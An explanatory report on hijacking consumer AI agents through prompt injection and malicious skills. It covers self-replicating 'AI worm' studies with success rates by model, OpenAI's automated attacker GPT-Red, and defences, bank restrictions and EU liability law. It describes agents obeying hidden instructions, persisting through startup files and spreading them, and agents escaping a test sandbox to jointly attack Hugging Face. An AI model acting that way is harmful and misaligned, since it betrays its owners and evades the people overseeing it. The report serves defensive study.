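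People seem willing to connect many of their accounts to an agent. Zuckerberg named linking email and calendars as a popular use of Muse, second to shopping, and took this as a sign that users trusted its security. Users also link bank accounts through Plaid, a company that connects payment apps to banks. Plaid told Meta that it had never seen such activity on any other service. Among active users who bought things through Muse, more than a quarter spent over $200 per purchase on average. This behavior shows how much risk users will accept, but it is weak evidence that the agent is safe.

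Meta says Muse Secure VM protects this data. A VM, or virtual machine, is a simulated computer that keeps its programs apart from others. Meta plans another version that would prevent even the company from seeing users' content, which implies that it can see that content now. Isolation helps against intruders, but it does not stop an agent with permission to read its owner's email from obeying instructions in a stranger's message.

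The remaining safeguard is that OpenAI's agents ask for confirmation before consequential steps. Each request takes away some of the convenience that people wanted, which is the reason OpenClaw's developers gave for letting commands run without confirmation. Meta also has a commercial reason to keep its checkout short. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, and that demand was already high enough for Meta to ask the payment company Stripe to raise its credit limits. Meta would also lose business from fraudulent purchases, so it has some reason to keep the check strict.

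OpenClaw gives reason to doubt that owners read what they approve. The installer's warnings were explicit, and Cruz blamed users who clicked "next, next, next, finish" to try the latest tool. He described others who responded to an error message by switching off the protection that caused it. But Cruz inferred these habits from the exposed instances and the setup process, and did not interview or observe the owners. People who run an experimental agent on a rented server may also be more willing to take risks than people who install an app from Meta. An approval request before one specific purchase is easier to judge than a general warning during installation.

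### Harm to real owners

Many of the best-known cases are researchers' demonstrations. MITRE (2026), a non-profit that advises the US government, described how researchers planted a poisoned skill on ClawHub that could run any code on a user's computer. They also exploited weaknesses in the registry to inflate the skill's download count to more than 4,000 within an hour, which made it look trustworthy. Download figures for real malicious skills are therefore less reliable, since criminals could have inflated them too.

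At first, the one-click flaw was also exploited only in demonstrations. On 3 February the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded only proof-of-concept code for it, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2026). A day later the University of Toronto told its staff that nobody had confirmed widespread exploitation.

Researchers quoted by Cruz set up a honeypot, a decoy OpenClaw instance, and the first probes arrived within minutes. Some attackers tried prompt injection. The more skilled ones ignored the AI and attacked the connection behind the control page, trying to bypass the password or make the program behave like an older, unpatched version.

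There is less evidence of successful attacks on real owners. In a press release carried by 01net, *Intruder Research Warns of Widespread Data Exposure Risks in Moltbot*, the security company Intruder said it had observed credential theft and other real exploitation. SecurityScorecard linked 549 exposed instances to earlier breaches, but the link is weak because a rented server can get an internet address that a previous customer used, and the breach may have happened before anyone installed OpenClaw. Koi found working malware in the registry, and one attacker's server still responded when the researchers contacted it, but the company counted skills, not victims.

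None of these reports includes the number of people who lost money or the amount they lost. Information stealers make losses hard to count because they copy passwords without disturbing the computer, and an owner whose wallet is emptied weeks later may never connect the theft to a skill. The reports also cover only OpenClaw. Muse and Dots have access to far more money, but Meta and OpenAI launched them only in September, and a theft through a hosted agent would appear first in the hosting company's records.

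## 2024–2026: Attacks that spread between agents

Each victim of the malicious skills on ClawHub had to find and install a skill, and nothing passed from one victim's agent to the next. Researchers have built attacks that do spread from victim to victim, and people use the name "AI worm" for two kinds of them.

One kind of attack is the self-replicating prompt injection, which can spread only among AI agents. The other is malware that uses a language model to work out how to break into each machine it reaches, and it can infect a computer whose owner has never used an agent.

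### When an attack dies out and when it spreads

Code Red spread because each infected machine found more than one new victim. The same condition applies to a self-replicating prompt injection. Suppose an infected agent sends the text to c people over the whole time it stays infected. A share s of them have an agent that reads the message, and each of those agents obeys the text and copies it onward with probability q. The number of new infections per infected agent is

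R = c × s × q

If an infected agent messages 50 contacts, 10 percent of them have an agent that reads the message, and each of those agents has a 2 percent chance of obeying and copying it, R is 50 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.1. An attacker who infected 100 agents directly would end up with about 111 before the attack died out. If 60 percent of contacts have such an agent and 5 percent of those agents obey, R is 50 × 0.60 × 0.05 = 1.5. Each generation is then 1.5 times as large as the one before, and the tenth generation from a single infected agent has about 58 members. Growth slows once many of the contacts are already infected, as it did for Code Red.

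These inputs are only illustrative. Fifty is the number of entries Melissa took from each address book, and an agent that wrote to everyone its owner knows, as ILOVEYOU did, would reach more people. An agent that stays infected for months would also reach more contacts than one whose owner cleans it the next day. Most of the experiments since 2024 measured q, the chance that an agent obeys a malicious message and copies it.

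### Morris II and AgentWorm

*Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) presented the first widely known experiment, Morris II, named after the Morris worm of 1988. It targeted email assistants that look up stored messages and show them to the model when it writes a reply. The assistants in the test were simplified programs built for research. After a message containing a self-replicating prompt entered one assistant's store, the model's output carried the prompt to another assistant, where it was stored again. A rival team later argued that Morris II could travel only one hop, from one agent to the next, and that it stopped working once the assistant no longer looked up the poisoned message.

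In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked several unmodified copies of OpenClaw running on one isolated machine and connected through a simulated chat channel. An infected agent tried to get another agent to save the attacker's instructions in the files that OpenClaw loads whenever it starts. The attack arrived through a web page, a skill, or a direct message in the chat. A trial counted as a success only if the victim saved the instructions, carried out a harmful command after a restart, and passed the instructions on without further help from the attacker.

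The team ran 2,250 trials across five models, and 63 percent succeeded. The infected agent could try up to three times, which raised the success rate for every model:

| Model | Success on first attempt | Success within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 62% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 46% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 40% |

Skills were the most reliable route, with an 82 percent success rate, compared with 55 percent for direct messages and 51 percent for web pages. Even Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model, accepted the malicious skill in about half of the trials. Owners on ClawHub also trusted skills more than they should have.

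How far the attack travelled also depended on the route. Zhang and colleagues started 90 chains and followed each for up to five hops. Chains that used a skill lasted 4.8 hops on average, and those that used a web page lasted 4.1, because the text stayed the same at every step. Chains that used direct messages lasted 3.0 hops because each agent rewrote the message in its own words, so an order from a coordinator gradually turned into a suggestion from a colleague.

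Zhang and colleagues then estimated the spread if every infected agent met five others per round of conversation. This gives 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 new infections per infected agent per round for Minimax-M2.5, and 2.0 for Kimi-K2.5. In a simulated population of 40,000 agents, 95 to 97 percent were infected in the long run if owners cleaned 5 percent of the infected agents each round, and 37 to 58 percent if owners cleaned half. The attack died out only when owners cleaned half of the infected agents per round and each agent met one other.

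This projection assumes that every contact runs an OpenClaw agent that reads the message, so s is 1. If only one contact in five did, each infected Kimi-K2.5 agent would infect 0.4 others per round instead of 2.0. The epidemic could still continue, because agents never removed the instructions themselves. In a separate test, all 90 infections survived five restarts. If owners cleaned 5 percent of infected agents per round, an infection would last 20 rounds on average, long enough to infect about eight others at 0.4 per round, provided that the agent kept meeting new ones.

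The test channel was also much quieter than a real one. Zhang and colleagues expect a real attack to spread more slowly, because other messages would distract the agents, and people in the channel might notice the odd requests.

### Crossing between different agent programs

Blaster could infect only machines with a particular Windows flaw, but a prompt injection is ordinary language, so it might work on agents that share no code. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) tested this on three open-source agent programs, whose names they withheld while the developers worked on fixes.

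All three programs store notes and task lists in files and run on a schedule to check for work. Zha and Wang found 31 such stores where an attacker could insert text that the program would later show to the model. Once the text was in a task list, the next scheduled check could make the agent act on it and post it to a shared channel, with no human action since the first message.

The attack made three hops within each program and, without any adaptation, three hops in a chain that crossed from one program to another. Zha and Wang also had an infected agent with few permissions pass the text to an agent that could run commands, which then carried out the attacker's instructions. Limiting one agent's permissions may therefore give its owner little protection if a more powerful agent trusts its messages.

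Every agent complied in tests on two models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Zha and Wang concluded that the weakness lies mainly in how agent programs are built, not in particular models. Two models are too few to support that, and both were old by May 2026. In AgentWorm, success varied from 40 to 84 percent in the same program, which suggests that the model matters a good deal. Zha and Wang's test of permissions is more convincing. The text survived in the agent's files but could not spread when messaging was switched off, and it spread but did not survive when file writing was switched off. Only switching off both stopped it completely, but an agent that can do neither is not much use.

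### Spreading by persuasion

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied whether agents would adopt and pass on an idea simply because another agent recommended it. They call such an idea a mind virus. Some of the ideas were harmless, such as a love of whales, and others were harmful, such as the belief that AI systems should dominate humans. To find effective versions, they had a language model write many variants, kept the ones that spread best, and repeated the process.

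In the first experiment, six agents worked together on a software project, and one of them started out infected. It could only send messages to the others. After 30 turns, the researchers checked whether the other agents had written the infected agent's idea into their own memory files. The AI supremacy idea spread among agents that ran on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 or Qwen 3.5 32B, but not among those on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless ideas spread more widely. Few ideas spread far when the infected agent could reach only one other agent, which had to persuade the rest.

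The second experiment resembled a large network of strangers. Two agents exchanged messages, then lost all memory of the conversation except what they had saved in files. Newly infected agents then met fresh ones, for up to ten hops. Ideas tended to lose their content as they spread. In one chain, agents kept passing on a message about the importance of American technology, but it turned into one about the importance of the computer's operating system. Versions with instructions to copy the text word for word kept their meaning much better.

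Instructions to do something specific spread steadily. The researchers tested four, ranging from saving a cryptocurrency advertisement to deleting the user's files. The first infected agent infected the other agent in 61 percent of its meetings. Later agents did so in 55 percent if they had saved the text in the file that defines their personality, which they read every time they start up. If they had saved it in another file, the rate was 17 percent, mostly because they never mentioned it. The attack grows if each infected agent meets more than 1/p others, where p is the success rate, so agents with the text in their personality file needed about two meetings each for it to grow, and the others needed about six.

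A model's general ability did not predict its resistance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune, and agents running on it deleted the instructions from their own files and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted strongly, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5. All four researchers work at Anthropic or belong to its fellowship programme. The result for Sonnet therefore favours their company, but they also reported Haiku's weakness.

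Agents with a job to do spread the text less, usually because they continued with the job and didn't return to the text. Agents told they were on a social network were more suspicious of what they read there.

### What stopped the attacks in the laboratory

Papadopoulos and colleagues got the largest effect by adding a paragraph to the agent's personality file that warned of patterns of thought that try to spread. This made the agents almost completely immune, and the protection held when the researchers developed new versions of the attack to defeat it. The warned agent often persuaded the infected one to delete the text.

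Warnings did much less in the AgentWorm study. Zhang and colleagues tested three levels of warning copied from ones that OpenClaw users had published. General advice to be careful reduced the attack's success rate from 65 to 55 percent. Adding a rule to treat web pages and messages as information, not as instructions, reduced it to 53 percent, and an explicit rule against changing configuration files at a stranger's request reduced it to 37 percent. The model often read the warning and the attacker's text in the same file, gave them equal authority, and followed whichever was more specific.

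The two studies never tried the same warning on the same attack, so it is unclear why one warning worked so much better. The warning in *Mind Viruses* described self-spreading text, while the AgentWorm warnings dealt with untrusted content in general. The AgentWorm attack text was also disguised as a routine setup step, which an agent may not recognise as self-spreading. The models differed too, as Zhang and colleagues tested warnings on four Chinese models, whereas Papadopoulos and colleagues had developed most of their harmful instructions on Claude Haiku 4.5.

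Controls outside the model gave clearer results. When Zhang and colleagues restricted the commands that OpenClaw could run, the harmful command never ran, but 75 percent of the agents still saved the attacker's text and 70 percent still passed it on. An owner would have seen no damage while the agent infected others. OpenClaw's sandbox stopped the attack in every trial. It discards changes to the agent's files at the end of each session, so the attacker's text could not survive a restart.

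Few owners seem to turn the sandbox on. Zhang and colleagues examined the 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files they found on GitHub in April 2026, and none enabled the sandbox. Fifty-one required a password or token for the control page, which keeps strangers out but doesn't stop an attack carried in a message that the agent reads in the normal way. People who publish their configuration may not be typical owners, and some of the files were templates. Still, the pattern resembles that of the Windows XP firewall, which was off by default before Service Pack 2.

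### OpenAI's single agents

OpenAI published "Self-replicating prompt injections exist" on 25 September 2026. Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that the company found the problem on 27 June while using GPT-Red, the automated attacker it trains its models against. The researchers rewarded GPT-Red for injections that made an agent both do something harmful and reproduce the injection where others could read it.

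CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) describes an example in which a user asked an agent to answer an email from a personal trainer's assistant and book a session. The agent followed hidden instructions in the email to reply in Spanish, and its reply contained a copy of them. In another example, the agent deleted a folder of reports and then copied the attack into a file. In a third, in the workplace chat program Slack, a series of messages gradually led the agent away from its task until it reposted the injected instructions. The email and file examples used versions of GPT-5.4-mini, and the Slack example used GPT-5.5.

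In each example, one simulated agent makes a copy, and OpenAI did not demonstrate a chain of agents. The examples show that a leading company's models can do this, but not how often they do. The email example would also make a poor worm as it stands, because a reply goes back to the sender, who in a two-person conversation already has the text. To spread, the injection would have to get the agent to write to someone new, and OpenAI designs its agents to ask the owner before sending email. But an owner who has just asked for a reply will probably approve it, and might not read the quoted text at the bottom.

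### Why the success rates differ so much

The lowest success rates come from a public competition in which the attacks did not need to spread. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models in 41 scenarios for a share of $40,000. An attempt succeeded if the agent carried out a specified harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, did not reveal this to the user in its final answer. In one scenario, the attack had to make an agent sorting email mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

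Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2 percent of attempts. The rate varied from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is far below the rates in the worm experiments:

| Study | What the attack had to do | Agents and hops | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Survive a restart, run a command, spread | Chains of up to 5 hops | 40–84%, by model |
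| Zha and Wang | Get the agent to comply | Chains of 3 hops | 100% on both models |
| Papadopoulos and colleagues | Act and save instructions to spread | Pairs, up to 10 hops | 61% at first, then 55% or 17% |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Do one harmful action, usually unnoticed | One agent, no spread | 0.5–8.5%, by model |

The percentages measure different things. The competition counted every attempt, including participants' first drafts and failed ideas, while the worm researchers first developed a text that worked and then measured how often it succeeded. Someone writing a real worm would also develop a working text first, so the chance q in the equation is closer to the higher rates, at least for the model used to test the text. The competition figures are better evidence of how much work it takes to find such a text. At 0.5 percent, it takes about 200 attempts on average, which a program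 can make quickly.

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is in a single turn. Their participants could see the conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that a stranger sending an email usually lacks. The rates are therefore too high for a typical attempt by a real attacker, but a finished attack that is reused could succeed more often.

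The competition also gave mixed evidence on whether one text can work on many kinds of agent. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several companies' models. But the organisers published 95 attacks that worked on Alibaba's Qwen model and failed on every closed model. A worm that worked on only some models would infect fewer agents in a population that used many models, much as Slammer could infect only machines that ran SQL Server.

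### How many contacts have an agent

Since a finished attack can succeed more than half the time, whether it spreads depends largely on how many of an owner's contacts have an agent. By Meta's figures, about 10 million of the roughly 380 million people in the US and Canada, or 2.6 percent, had a Muse account in October 2026. At that rate, an owner with 50 contacts would have about 1.3 with an account on average, so R would exceed 1 only if more than three quarters of their agents obeyed and copied the text. If only the 2.5 million people who used Muse every day count, the average is 0.3 contacts, and the attack would die out even if every agent obeyed.

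The threshold falls as the other numbers rise. If an agent wrote to 500 contacts, it would reach about 13 Muse accounts, and a success rate of 8 percent would be enough. The same holds for 50 contacts if ten times as many people have an account. The calculation also leaves out Dots and other agents. People who use agents probably know one another more often than chance would suggest, and many work in the same companies. But not everyone who has an account has connected their email to it.

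On Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, nearly every contact is an agent. Papadopoulos and colleagues could not get an attack to spread on a private copy of Moltbook they had built. The agents distrusted posts more than direct messages, and other posts diluted the attacker's text, so each repost was weaker than the last. The researchers had moderate success on Gemini 3 Flash only after combining the text with an ordinary malicious program that rewrote the victim's files. A high share of agents is therefore not enough for an attack to spread if few of them pay attention to a given post.

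### Malware that carries its own language model

The other kind of AI worm does not need its victims to have an agent. The machine learning security research group cleverhans describes a worm that combines a language model with software for planning, memory and tool use. It spreads through a network of servers, workstations and small connected devices. The model is small enough to run on a single graphics processor (GPU). Infected machines with a GPU run the model, and the others send their queries to them.

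The worm's author therefore does not have to pay for computing power. Scientific American notes that the researchers did not use models from companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which could close an attacker's account. David Lie, a professor at the University of Toronto who was not directly involved in the work, told the magazine it was a "wake-up call".

The worms of 2001 to 2003 attacked one flaw or a short list of flaws, and patching those flaws stopped them. A worm that can choose a different approach for each machine has more possible victims, so fewer of its attempts fail. Slammer made thousands of attempts a second, but a language model needs time to examine each target, so a worm that relies on one probably makes far fewer attempts and would not necessarily spread faster.

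How far such a worm would spread outside a test network depends on how many real machines have a weakness that a model of this size can find, and the researchers cannot learn that from tests on their own machines. Home computers with powerful graphics cards would be the most useful to it, as computers with broadband were to spammers in 2003.

### What has spread outside laboratories

Several people have tried to release a self-replicating prompt injection, but no public evidence shows that one has spread widely. Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts in real activity on Moltbook, none very successful. According to CBINEWS, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that it had seen no sign of such attacks outside its training environments.

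In July 2026, an attack spread among agents without any injected text. During a test of hacking skills at OpenAI, agents escaped from their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Cross reports that the intrusion lasted about four and a half days and that investigators recovered some 17,600 of the agents' actions. An independent investigation by the evaluator METR, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated on a message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. These agents had been set to work on hacking, so the case is weak evidence about whether an agent that manages a family's calendar would join in. It does show that hundreds of agents can attack together before anyone stops them.

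The lack of known epidemics is only weak evidence that none has happened. A self-replicating prompt injection would spread from contact to contact, as Melissa and ILOVEYOU did, so network telescopes would not detect it. In 1999 and 2000 the flood of identical emails made the worms obvious. Agents that reword each message would not produce identical copies, though the rewording would also weaken the attack. Meta and OpenAI are best placed to notice an epidemic because Muse and Dots run on their servers, where the companies could look for instructions that recur across many users' agents. Nobody can monitor OpenClaw agents as broadly.

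## 2025–2026: How companies, intermediaries and governments have responded so far

Vendors have tried to train models to resist prompt injection, and have tried to limit what an agent can do when that training fails. Skill registries and banks have added their own rules, and governments have mostly offered guidance.

### Training against an automated attacker

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a language model that the company trained to write prompt injections. OpenAI trained it alongside a group of defender models, in simulated tasks where GPT-Red controlled one piece of what a defender read, such as the body of an email or a banner on a web page. OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red when its text made a defender do something harmful. It rewarded defenders for resisting the attack and still finishing their task, so that they wouldn't learn to be safe by refusing everything. As the defenders improved,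 GPT-Red had to find new attacks. OpenAI then used those attacks to train GPT-5.6, and keeps GPT-Red private.

To compare GPT-Red with human testers, OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' competition and had both attack GPT-5.1, an older model. GPT-Red succeeded in 84 percent of the scenarios and the human testers in 13 percent. Part of the gap may be because a program can make far more attempts than a person.

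GPT-Red also attacked an agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulated copy, then used what it had learned on the real one. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, made the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. An attacker who can build a good enough copy of an agent may therefore be able to prepare an attack without alerting anyone.

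OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the version trained against GPT-Red, failed six times less often on its hardest test of direct prompt injection than the company's best model of four months earlier. It found no loss in the model's general abilities. How often attacks still succeed depends on the test:

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | 0.05% |
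| Several tests of attacks hidden in web pages and developer tools | under 3% |
| "Stronger" prompt injections | about 3.8% |
| Forged reasoning in the style of the model's own notes | under 10%, from over 95% on GPT-5.1 |

The 3.8 percent figure comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*, and the other figures come from OpenAI. A direct injection usually means text that the attacker addresses to the model, rather than text hidden in something the model reads. If OpenAI uses the term that way, its sixfold improvement may not apply to an agent that reads a stranger's email.

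If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 3.8 percent success rate would have an even chance of succeeding within 18 attempts. At 0.05 percent, it would take about 1,400. The training means attackers need more attempts, but sending 1,400 messages would not have been a serious obstacle for a spammer in 2005. As in the competition, the rates are averages over many attacks, so 0.05 percent could mean that one attack in 2,000 works on most agents that share the model.

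These results fit what OpenAI wrote seven months earlier, in December 2025, when it compared prompt injection to online scams and said the problem was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI hoped to find attacks before outsiders did. Its automated attacker could learn more from each failure than a criminal could, because it could read the target model's reasoning, which OpenAI hides from users. The self-replicating injections of June 2026 support this hope, because OpenAI found them in its own training before anyone is known to have used them.

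OpenAI already applies this training to the models it releases, but has measured the effect only on its own tests. There is no count of victims, so nobody can tell whether fewer owners have been harmed.

### Limiting what an agent can do

The alternative is to assume that some attacks will succeed and make sure they achieve little. David C's rule, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading, is of this kind. One way to follow it is to split the agent in two. Suppose an owner asks an agent to put the plumber's proposed appointment in the calendar:

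1. The first model sees only the owner's request. It writes a fixed list of steps: find the plumber's latest email, get a date and time from it, and add them to the calendar.
2. The second model reads the email but has no tools, so it can't send or delete anything.
3. Ordinary software checks that the second model has returned a date and a time, and rejects anything else.
4. The software adds the appointment.

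If the email contains a hidden command to forward the owner's tax documents, the second model may try to follow it, but it can't forward anything. The worst the attacker can do is put a wrong date in the calendar.

The drawback is that the steps are fixed before the agent reads the email. The owner can't ask it to "do whatever the plumber needs", because the steps would then depend on a stranger's text. Most inbox work involves such requests, so the strictest design rules out much of what people want an agent for.

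*Agentic AI and Security* (2025), an article for software developers, proposes a looser version. An agent is most dangerous when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out, and the article advises splitting a job so that no part has all three. The agent that resigned on its owner's behalf had all three. The article also recommends working in small steps that a person can review, though this takes the owner time. In October 2025 it concluded that there were "zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks".

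Companies whose services agents use can impose limits too. Since August 2026, the German bank Scalable Capital has let customers use ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to analyse their investments and place trades (Hong 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*). Customers have to approve each trade, and the assistants can't make payments or withdraw money, so a deceived assistant could propose a bad trade but could not empty the account.

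Permission limits also work only if the agent program applies them correctly. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that the security company Trail of Bits audited OpenClaw in 2026 and confirmed 24 flaws, 2 of high severity and 16 of medium. In several cases a restriction was lost when one request led to another, or OpenClaw checked one action and then carried out a different one. The auditors also advised that a permission should stop applying as soon as the owner withdraws it, even to a task already under way. OpenClaw's developers fixed every finding that could be acted on, but owners have to install the fixes, and most had been slow to install those released in January.

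### Skill registries

Registries can remove a malicious skill or refuse to list it. In June 2026 the company Manifold Security found 23 skills on ClawHub with names that made them look like official OpenClaw products. DoNews' *ClawHub插件市场现23个冒名官方技能* reports that ClawHub tightened its naming rules the same day and removed all 23 within two days. None contained known malicious code, so the removal was a precaution.

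Scanning for malicious code has worked less well. The security company AIR wrote a harmless fake skill as a test, and it passed scanners made by Cisco and NVIDIA. AIR says the skill reached 26,000 agents (Constantin, 2026, *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*). AIR sells security, so it has an interest in showing that other companies' scanners fail, but in November it found the same failure with real malware.

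ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes malware distributed in "improved" copies of popular skills. Each copy contained the genuine updater for the text editor Notepad++, with its valid digital signature. When the updater started, it loaded a malicious file that the attacker had substituted for the original in the same folder. One of these skills was still listed on skills.sh, where it had passed three separate security checks.

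The attacker's original account had disappeared by then, but this did little because the copies of the malicious files no longer depended on it. AIR counted 487 public copies on 26 November. Most were forks, copies that other users had made of the attacker's projects. Twenty were in real developers' projects, which the attacker had altered with a stolen access code.

A skill can also change after it has passed a check. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes attackers who copied existing skills and later added code to steal passwords. One family of skills had 1.7 million downloads, though MITRE's test on ClawHub showed that attackers can easily inflate download counts. To catch such changes, a registry would have to scan every update.

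Access to scanning also depends on what customers pay. Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026) reports that Anthropic opened its add-on marketplace to teams of 2 to 150 people in February 2026. When it began scanning add-ons for malicious code in August, it did so only for Enterprise customers, who must buy at least 20 seats, and told everyone else to read the code themselves. A ten-person company could get the check only by paying for twice as many seats as it needs, and few small companies have someone who could spot a disguised Notepad++ updater.

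### Banks refuse agents

The most forceful response so far has come from American banks. On 13 October 2026 Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, said the bank was blocking outside agents from customers' accounts. A spokesperson told Hong that the bank turns away agents it detects using customers' login details, but supports data sharing that customers authorise through open banking providers such as Plaid, which Muse uses.

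Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported nine days later that Morgan Stanley had also begun blocking agents, and that Bank of America and Citi were restricting them. Most banks either gave agents read-only access to account information or were moving towards this. Like Scalable Capital's ban on payments, read-only access limits what a hijacked agent can do, but the agent can still reveal a customer's balance to a stranger.

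Banks struggle to distinguish an agent from its owner when it uses the owner's password. Mills's anonymous sources said many banks could not tell whether the customer had asked for what an agent was doing. Some agents had contacted call centres or seemed to act without instructions. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not seen "rogue" agents on its systems. The reports do not show whether the odd behaviour came from a stranger's hidden instructions, a mistake by the agent or a vague request from the owner, and each would need a different remedy.

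An agent that buys something with a shopper's permission raises a similar problem, because the bank may see what the agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) describes a November discussion among bankers about how a bank could verify what a shopper had delegated.

Meta and Sierra, a company that makes AI customer service agents, are developing a proposed standard called the Personal Agent Protocol, or "Poppy", which would let an agent identify itself to a company and show that it has the customer's permission. Like sender authentication for email, it would help companies treat known agents differently from unknown ones. It would not detect an agent that had followed instructions in a stranger's email, because that agent would still identify itself truthfully and have its owner's general permission.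 To catch this, a bank would need to know what the owner had asked for in each case.

The blocks are in force, but no bank has published how many agents they stopped or whether fraud fell. If JPMorgan blocks Muse but allows Plaid, customers have a reason to use Plaid's connection, which has narrower permissions. But if a bank blocks agents entirely, some customers will look for one that it fails to recognise.

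### Who could stop a hijacked agent

Nobody can stop every hijacked agent, but several companies can each block some of what one does. Meta and OpenAI can switch off agents that run on their own servers. An OpenClaw agent that uses a commercial model stops working if the model's provider closes the account, though the owner can run a free model at home instead. A bank or mail service can withdraw the agent's access to the account it provides, but not to the owner's other accounts. A registry can delete a skill, but the skill stays on computers where owners have already installed it.

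ClawHub used these powers against a whole group of skills when it removed the 23, and the banks used them to block whole groups of agents. No company seems to have announced that it found one customer's hijacked agent, stopped it and told the owner, as Comcast did with infected computers in 2004. Meta and OpenAI may have done so without announcing it.

### Guidance from governments

Government guidance on agents is voluntary and aimed mainly at organisations. In the December 2025 post that set out the rule on privileges, David C warned against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection and advised developers to record an agent's failed actions. Attackers usually need several attempts to perfect an attack, so repeated failures may be the first sign of one. He also suggested that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

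In May 2026 Britain's cyber security centre joined five agencies from the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand in issuing stricter advice. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) tells organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad access to sensitive data. In one of its examples, a company's purchasing agent has access to the finance system, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. Nobody notices for some time, because the records show these as the actions of a trusted agent.

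The guidance also warns against checking permissions only once, when an agent starts. Trail of Bits later found a similar weakness in OpenClaw. Four months after the agencies advised companies to keep agents away from sensitive data, Meta launched an agent and invited households to connect their email and bank accounts to it.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the national standards institute NIST, asked the public in January 2026 how developers could make agents more secure, and gave hijacking as one of the risks (CAISI, 2026). The law firm Pillsbury expects that NIST's wider initiative on agent standards may later influence what government agencies require of suppliers and how regulators supervise companies. NIST's standards are not binding by themselves, and nobody has measured whether any of this guidance has changed how people build or use agents.

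### Who pays for the harm

Anderson attributed the insecurity of early Windows partly to Microsoft not paying for the damage. In the European Union, software makers will soon be liable for some kinds of damage. A directive adopted in 2024 treats software, including AI, as a product and makes its maker liable for harm from a defect even if the maker was not careless. The rules apply to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, a date the EU has corrected by one day, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The firm adds that failing to supply security updates can count as a defect, and that a company cannot use a contract to exclude its liability, the way software licences did in 2003.

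Some of the details would help a person whose agent followed a stranger's instructions. A court may presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove, and few people could prove why a language model followed an instruction. In most countries, makers can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect when they released the product. That defence looks weak for prompt injection, which researchers named in 2022 and OpenAI has called "a hard, open problem". A court would still have to decide whether an agent with a weakness that nobody knows how to remove is defective or is as safe as its buyers can expect.

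The largest gap is financial. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that the directive covers injury, psychological harm and the destruction of personal data, but not financial losses. The maker might have to pay if an injected instruction made an agent delete a family's photographs, but the directive would not help if the agent transferred the family's savings instead. JPMorgan has warned customers that they will bear the losses if they give their login details to an agent. The directive also applies only to software that someone supplies commercially, so it probably does not cover the volunteers who work on OpenClaw.

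Less than four months before the directive's rules were due to apply, Reed Smith found that only three of the 27 member states (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) had finished writing it into national law. Twelve had drafts, seven had taken first steps and five had made no visible progress. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, found that Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December, five days before the deadline.

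As adopted in 2024, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of connected products to ship them with secure default settings. Microsoft did this voluntarily, but only in 2004. The Act's main duties were to start only in December 2027.

The European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposed directive on AI liability. In October 2026, Jahangir interviewed the lawmaker Brando Benifei about the gaps this left, including how to divide responsibility among the companies that build, sell and run an AI system (*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, 2026). Lawmakers disagree about whether to revive the proposal. A Green member said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative," rejecting the argument that liability would hold back innovation (Stanciuc, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, 2026).

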